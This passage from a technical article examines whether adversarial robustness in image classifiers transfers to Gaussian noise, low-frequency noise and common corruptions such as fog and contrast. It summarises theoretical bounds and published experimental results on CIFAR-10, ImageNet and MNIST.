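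The same formula can reproduce the trade-off seen in adversarial training. In an invented example, a linear classifier starts with evenly spread weights and its nearest error at a distance of 0.23. Suppose adversarial training doubles this distance, which makes the classifier more robust to attacks, but also raises the low-frequency share of the squared weights from 0.9% to 10%. The error rate then falls from 1% to less than 2 in a million in ordinary Gaussian noise, but rises from 1% to about 8% in low-frequency noise. A linear classifier becomes less robust to a type of noise whenever the movement that the noise causes towards the boundary grows by a larger factor than the distance to the boundary.

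### A bound for any classifier and any Gaussian noise

The isoperimetric inequality extends to noise that is stronger in some directions than in others. The derivation below assumes the inequality for noise that is equally strong in all directions.

The noisy image is x + Az, where x is the original image, z is Gaussian noise with standard deviation 1 in every direction, and A is a matrix that stretches or shrinks the noise in each direction. The largest standard deviation of Az in any direction is s.

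1. The values of z for which x + Az is an error form a set with probability μ.
2. By the inequality with σ = 1, at least half of all z lie within −Φ⁻¹(μ) of that set.
3. Multiplying by A makes no distance more than s times longer, so at least half of the noisy images lie within −sΦ⁻¹(μ) of an error.

If D is the median distance from a noisy image to the nearest error, then for μ below one half,

$$D \le -s\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu).$$

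The only change is that s replaces σ. Prescott and colleagues proved a version that also covers ℓ∞ distance, for noise present in every direction. They also showed that, for ℓ2 distance, a flat boundary perpendicular to the direction of strongest noise reaches the bound exactly, so no tighter bound is possible without knowing more about the classifier.

The bound quickly becomes weak as noise of the same overall strength occupies fewer dimensions. The rows below use all the dimensions, the 675 that pass through Yin's low-pass filter for CIFAR-10, the 27 from the example above, and the three that shift a whole colour channel up or down:

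| Dimensions with noise | Standard deviation in each | Maximum D if 1% of noisy images are errors | Error rate needed to guarantee D of at most 0.23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,072 | 0.10 | 0.23 | 1% |
| 675 | 0.21 | 0.50 | 14% |
| 27 | 1.07 | 2.48 | 41% |
| 3 | 3.20 | 7.44 | 47% |

With noise in 27 dimensions, a 1% error rate guarantees only that half of the noisy images have an error within an ℓ2 distance of 2.48, which is nearly half the typical length of the noise. Adversarial training on CIFAR-10 usually uses an ℓ2 radius of 1 or less, so errors at that distance would not count as adversarial examples.

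The guarantee in the other direction also weakens for low-frequency noise. If the median noisy image is 0.5 from the nearest error, ordinary Gaussian noise with σ = 0.1 can cause errors at most 3 times in 10 million. At the same median distance, the limit for low-frequency noise of the same length is 32%.

The theory applies even less to fog and reduced contrast, because neither is simply Gaussian noise. Reducing contrast turns each image into a single new image, so there is no distribution of noisy copies to which the inequality could apply. Fog can move a CIFAR-10 image many times farther than the radius used in training, and we can't infer from the absence of errors within 0.5 of the clean image whether the model will misclassify a specific image at a distance of 10.

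Theoretical results about other kinds of change are also conditional. *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* analyses misleading correlations in the training data. It uses a simplified form of adversarial training in which one classifier generates the perturbations and a second learns from them. Whether adversarial training helps or harms in this setting depends largely on how well the individual features separate the classes.

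The mathematics therefore does not support the claim that adversarial robustness brings corruption robustness in general, and the linear example with low-frequency noise is a counterexample. The measured losses in accuracy on fog and contrast also contradict the claim, but they are consistent with all of the theorems.

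## Transfer between adversarial, noise and corruption robustness

The theory leaves open whether a real network that learns to withstand one kind of disturbance will also withstand another. Experiments on this are easier to interpret if one separates two differences between attacks and corruptions. An attack searches for the worst change to an image, while a corruption picks a change at random or by a fixed rule. Attacks and corruptions also draw on different sets of changes, which disturb an image in different directions. The table shows how the two differences can combine:

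| Disturbance | How it picks the change | Changes available |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | At random | Independent changes to every value |
| ℓ2 attack | By searching for the worst | Any change up to a fixed length |
| Fog in the benchmarks | At random | Cloud patterns, with fading |
| Adversarial fog | By searching for the worst | Cloud patterns |

An ℓ2 attack and benchmark fog differ in both respects. If adversarial training fails to help with fog, that alone doesn't show which difference is responsible.

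### From noise to attacks

Gaussian noise and ℓ2 attacks can both disturb an image in any direction, so comparing them mainly tests average case against worst case. Rusak and colleagues fine-tuned an ImageNet ResNet-50 with noise of standard deviation 0.5 on half of each batch, then attacked it. The table gives accuracy in per cent, and the next subsection explains worst-case noise:

| Training | Clean | ℓ2 attack, radius 0.12 | ℓ∞ attack, radius 0.001 |
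|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 75.2 | 41.1 | 18.1 |
| Gaussian noise | 75.3 | 49.0 | 28.1 |
| Worst-case noise | 75.7 | 50.1 | 28.6 |
| Adversarial training | 60.5 | 58.1 | 58.5 |

Training on noise made the network somewhat more robust to attacks without lowering its clean accuracy. But the ℓ∞ attack lowered the noise-trained network's accuracy by 47 points, compared with 57 for the standard network and 2 for the adversarially trained one.

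These attacks were also very weak. An ℓ∞ radius of 0.001 is about a quarter of one step on the 0 to 255 pixel scale, and the usual CIFAR-10 training radius is 31 times as large. Rusak and colleagues used the attacks only to check that noise training had not made the network easier to attack.

Noise training gives almost no benefit against stronger attacks. In *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?*, Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2019) trained a ResNet-18 to sort ImageNet photographs into birds, dogs, insects, primates and fish. They trained one version on ten corruptions, including Gaussian noise. Under PGD, it kept 1% of its clean accuracy, while the standard model kept 0% and a model trained against PGD kept 42%. The ℓ∞ radii ranged from about 1.3 to 13 on the 0 to 255 scale, so even the smallest was five times the radius Rusak and colleagues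 used. The two results are compatible if noise training moves the nearest errors only slightly farther from the original image.

The gains were larger on MNIST's handwritten digits, where Gaussian augmentation raised accuracy from 73.2% to 89.2% under an ℓ2 attack of radius 1.5, and from 55.8% to 73.6% under an ℓ∞ attack of radius 0.1.

### Searching for the worst noise

Rusak and colleagues also ran an experiment in which almost the only change was from average-case to worst-case noise. They trained a second network, a noise generator, to produce the noise that most degraded the classifier's performance. The generator applied the same function to every pixel separately, so its noise was independent from pixel to pixel, like Gaussian noise. It could vary how often large and small values occurred, but it couldn't create a pattern across the image.

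They then trained a classifier and a generator against each other. The table gives the median ℓ2 length of noise needed to make each classifier err:

| Training | Gaussian noise | Worst-case noise |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 39.0 | 15.7 |
| Gaussian noise | 74.8 | 31.8 |
| Worst-case noise | 136.7 | 95.4 |

Robustness transferred well between Gaussian noise and worst-case noise. Training on Gaussian noise doubled the amount of worst-case noise the classifier could tolerate, and training on worst-case noise more than tripled its tolerance of Gaussian noise.

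Against ordinary attacks, however, training on the generator's worst-case noise was only about one percentage point better than training on Gaussian noise. Worst-case noise is much weaker than an ordinary attack. An ℓ2 attack of radius 0.12 makes the standard network misclassify more than half of all images. Worst-case noise needed an ℓ2 norm over 100 times as large to cause errors. Most of an attack's strength evidently comes from coordinating its changes across the pixels of a particular image, which independent noise cannot do.

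### From attacks to noise on MNIST

Adversarial training made the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues better at handling noise, but their MNIST network became worse. Ford and colleagues measured these accuracies in per cent:

| Disturbance | Standard | Adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.2 | 98.4 |
| Gaussian noise, standard deviation 0.3 | 96.9 | 78.2 |
| Pepper noise | 81.4 | 27.5 |
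| Noise made from the 100 main patterns in the data | 63.3 | 47.1 |
| Random warping | 89.5 | 93.2 |

The ℓ2 distance from the clean image doesn't explain this network's loss of accuracy on Gaussian noise. Mądry and colleagues trained it at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.3, which allows perturbations with an ℓ2 length of up to 8.4 on a 28-by-28 image. Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.3 typically has the same length before clipping. But about a third of the noise values exceed 0.3 in magnitude, which is the most the attack can change any pixel.

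A network can exploit this limit by thresholding its input. Nearly every MNIST pixel is either black (0) or white (1). The attack can raise a black pixel to at most 0.3 and lower a white one to at least 0.7. If the first layer turns everything below 0.5 into 0 and everything above it into 1, the attack has no effect on these pixels. Ford and colleagues cite an earlier observation that the network of Mądry and colleagues seems to threshold its input.

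Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 pushes a black pixel above the 0.5 threshold, or a white one below it, about 5% of the time. That flips about 37 of the 784 pixels completely. Pepper noise turns random pixels black. This changes a white pixel by the full 1.0, so the threshold offers no protection.

Thresholding therefore explains why robustness to the attack did not bring robustness to noise. The network did worse than a standard one, probably because thresholding turns moderate errors into full-sized ones before it can average neighbouring pixels, whereas a standard network can average them while the errors are still small.

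Ford and colleagues replied that MNIST is a special case, because this network violates the linear assumption behind their argument. A short calculation supports them. Suppose a linear classifier spreads its weights evenly over k pixels and withstands every ℓ∞ change up to 0.3. Its boundary must be at an ℓ2 distance d of at least 0.3√k, so by the linear formula its error rate μ in this noise satisfies

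$$\mu \le \Phi\!\left(-\frac{0.3\sqrt{k}}{0.3}\right) = \Phi(-\sqrt{k}).$$

With only ten pixels, that is less than 1 in 1,000. The MNIST network misclassified 21.8% of the noisy digits.

The reply is correct, but it weakens their claim. Whether adversarial robustness improves robustness to noise depends on how the network becomes adversarially robust, which accuracy under attack doesn't measure.

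Rusak and colleagues found that adversarial training lowered accuracy on MNIST-C, a wider set of corrupted digits. The adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues averaged 75.6%, compared with 86.9% for a standard network of the same design. A network trained against ℓ2 attacks showed a smaller drop, with 87.0% against 89.8% for its standard counterpart. This fits the thresholding explanation, since an ℓ2 attack can concentrate its whole change on a few pixels and push them across a threshold. The comparison is only suggestive, though, because the two adversarially trained networks had different designs.

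### Whether the two kinds of robustness are independent

Laugros and colleagues also tested the opposite direction, from attacks to corruptions. They divided each network's accuracy on corrupted images by its clean accuracy. The table gives the result in per cent for the standard model and the one trained against PGD:

| Corruption | Standard | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Blur | 78 | 94 |
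| Gaussian noise | 81 | 95 |
| Periodic interference | 81 | 88 |
| Vertical flip | 78 | 79 |
| Obstruction | 95 | 94 |
| Colour change | 72 | 69 |
| Rotation | 94 | 91 |
| Brightness | 94 | 87 |
| Translation | 89 | 81 |
| Contrast | 87 | 75 |
| Average | 85 | 85 |

Adversarial training changed the scores for blur, noise and contrast by 12 points or more, but these changes cancelled out in the average. Laugros and colleagues concluded from the equal averages that adversarial robustness and robustness to common corruptions are independent, which the individual scores don't support. None of the ten corruptions is chosen to be a worst case for the model, so the difference between average and worst case can't explain why some scores rose and others fell, and the kind of corruption must matter.

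The average also depends on the choice of corruptions. Laugros and colleagues found that training on one type of noise protects against other types, and that the same is true of blur, so they kept only one type of each. ImageNet-C has three types of noise and four of blur. If the extra types had shown the same gains, including them would have raised the average from 83% to 88%, and the same network would have seemed to benefit from adversarial training.

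A more recent claim that adversarial and corruption robustness are separate comes from *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025). The study narrowed an internal bottleneck in vision transformers, which limits how much information they can carry. Accuracy on CIFAR-10-C fell from 77.2% to 50.2% along with clean accuracy, while adversarial robustness stayed low at every width. The paper presents this as evidence that adversarial vulnerability is not just a lack of capacity. But the experiment is weak evidence about whether the two kinds of robustness are linked, because adversarial robustness was already too low to fall much further and because the experiment varied the network's capacity rather than the type of disturbance.

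Correlations across models can also depend on the strength of the attack. *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness* (2025) compared models' accuracy under attack with their scores on many other benchmarks. The correlations varied widely between benchmarks, and some changed significantly as the perturbation radius increased.

### From one attack to another

Testing an adversarially trained network on a different attack still measures worst-case performance, but over a different set of image changes. Kang, Sun and colleagues ran such tests with ResNet-50s on ImageNet-100 in *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* (2019). Besides ℓp attacks, they used an attack on the coefficients that JPEG compression stores and an "elastic" attack that shifts pixels to warp the picture smoothly. Training on large warps improved accuracy against them but reduced it against every other attack.

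Their follow-up, *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019), added worst-case versions of fog, snow and Gabor noise, a wavy pattern. The fog attack uses the diamond-square algorithm, as the benchmarks do, but searches for the settings that do the most harm. A network's score for each attack is its total accuracy across six attack strengths, as a percentage of the total of the best accuracies achieved by training against that attack. A score of 100 means the network did as well as networks trained against the attack.

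The table gives the scores for ℓ∞ adversarial training, with radii on the 0 to 255 scale. The last column is the average score over six attacks not used in training: ℓ1, elastic, JPEG, fog, snow and Gabor noise.

| Training radius | Clean accuracy | Score, ℓ∞ attack | Average score, six other attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (standard) | 86.7 | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| 1 | 86.2 | 46.4 | 30.7 |
| 4 | 83.9 | 72.1 | 42.3 |
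| 8 | 79.8 | 82.6 | 42.2 |
| 16 | 74.5 | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| 32 | 70.8 | 88.1 | 31.8 |

Robustness to ℓ∞ attacks carried over to the other attacks up to a radius of about 4 to 8. Beyond that, the network kept improving against ℓ∞ attacks up to a radius of 16 but became less robust to the others. ℓ2 training transferred better, with an average of up to 50.7. Training against ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks together raised this only to 50.9.

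ℓ2 training substantially improved robustness to every attack except fog. Worst-case fog does not make the pictures unrecognizable, because networks trained against it reached 64.7% accuracy at its greatest strength. This is the clearest evidence that the kind of change matters in its own right. Training and testing both used worst cases, and the robustness still did not carry over to fog.

Average-case and worst-case distortions also affect classifiers differently. Kang and colleagues found that random versions of their new attacks had little effect, while optimized versions caused high-confidence mistakes. The optimized snowflakes did so despite being fainter than the random ones.

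Training on random image changes, without attacks, can also give some protection against worst-case fog. AugMix raised a ResNet-50's fog score from 15.8 to 28.6, and adding Gaussian noise to small patches of the training images raised it to 23.9, though both scores are far below 100.

Results can seem to conflict when attacks are confused with ordinary corruptions. Kang and colleagues found that adversarial training helped against elastic and JPEG attacks. Rusak and colleagues thought their own findings contradicted this, but they had tested the ordinary elastic and JPEG corruptions in ImageNet-C, on which an adversarially trained ResNet-152 was slightly less accurate than a standard one. A standard ResNet-50 scores only 1.8 against the JPEG attack, which leaves a lot of room for adversarial training to help. Ordinary JPEG compression does much less harm, so the adversarially trained model's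 lower clean accuracy can easily outweigh any benefit.

*Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (2019) proves, for an artificial classification problem, that robustness can fail to transfer even between two simple norms. An ℓ∞ attack can alter many weak features slightly, while an ℓ1 attack, which limits the total size of all changes, can reverse one strong feature. A classifier can gain some robustness to either attack by ignoring the features that attack targets, but it can't gain robustness to both at once.

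### Certified classifiers on corrupted images

Randomized smoothing turns accuracy in noise into a guarantee against attacks, so it might seem to combine both kinds of robustness. Sun, Mehra and colleagues (2022), in *A Spectral View of Randomized Smoothing under Common Corruptions*, tested whether the guarantees survive when the input is already corrupted. They measured the average certified radius, which is the ℓ2 distance within which the vote provably cannot change. A wrong answer counts as zero, so the measure reflects both accuracy and the size of the guarantee. The table gives results for networks trained with Gaussian augmentation:

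| Test images | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.461 | 0.600 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.448 | 0.342 |
| JPEG compression | 0.440 | 0.507 |
| Brightness | 0.439 | 0.419 |
| Defocus blur | 0.380 | 0.174 |
| Fog | 0.187 | 0.013 |
| Contrast | 0.137 | 0.027 |

On CIFAR-10, the average radius falls by 59% in fog and 70% at low contrast, but by only 3% under Gaussian noise. On ImageNet, it falls almost to zero in fog. The guarantee uses the same worst-case criterion for every image, so these differences come from the corruption already in the image.

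This is consistent with the guarantee for the clean image, because the guarantee covers only changes within the certified radius. With the settings that Sun and colleagues used on CIFAR-10, that radius could not exceed about 0.95, and severe fog moves an image about ten times as far.

Sun and colleagues attributed the losses to low-frequency corruptions, and their tests with added stripes also gave small certified radii at low to middle frequencies. But brightness, which they classed as low-frequency, hardly reduced the CIFAR-10 radius. Brightness is also an exception to the frequency explanation for adversarial training. They did not compare the noise-trained networks with standard ones, so the results don't show how much of the weakness came from noise training.

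Methods that adapt a network to corrupted test images often work for ordinary classifiers but were ineffective for these certified ones. Sun and colleagues had more success with FourierMix, an augmentation method that randomly alters each frequency of a training image in proportion to that frequency's original strength. They combined it with a loss term that penalizes inconsistent predictions on altered copies of an image. On CIFAR-10, the combination raised the average radius from 0.187 to 0.275 in fog and from 0.137 to 0.220 at low contrast.

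A simpler consistency term, used with Gaussian noise alone, had already raised these figures to 0.235 and 0.185, so FourierMix accounts for only part of the gain. The combined method improved on the simpler one in fog and contrast while keeping almost the same radius in Gaussian noise. On ImageNet, none of the methods tested gave a radius above 0.041 in fog.
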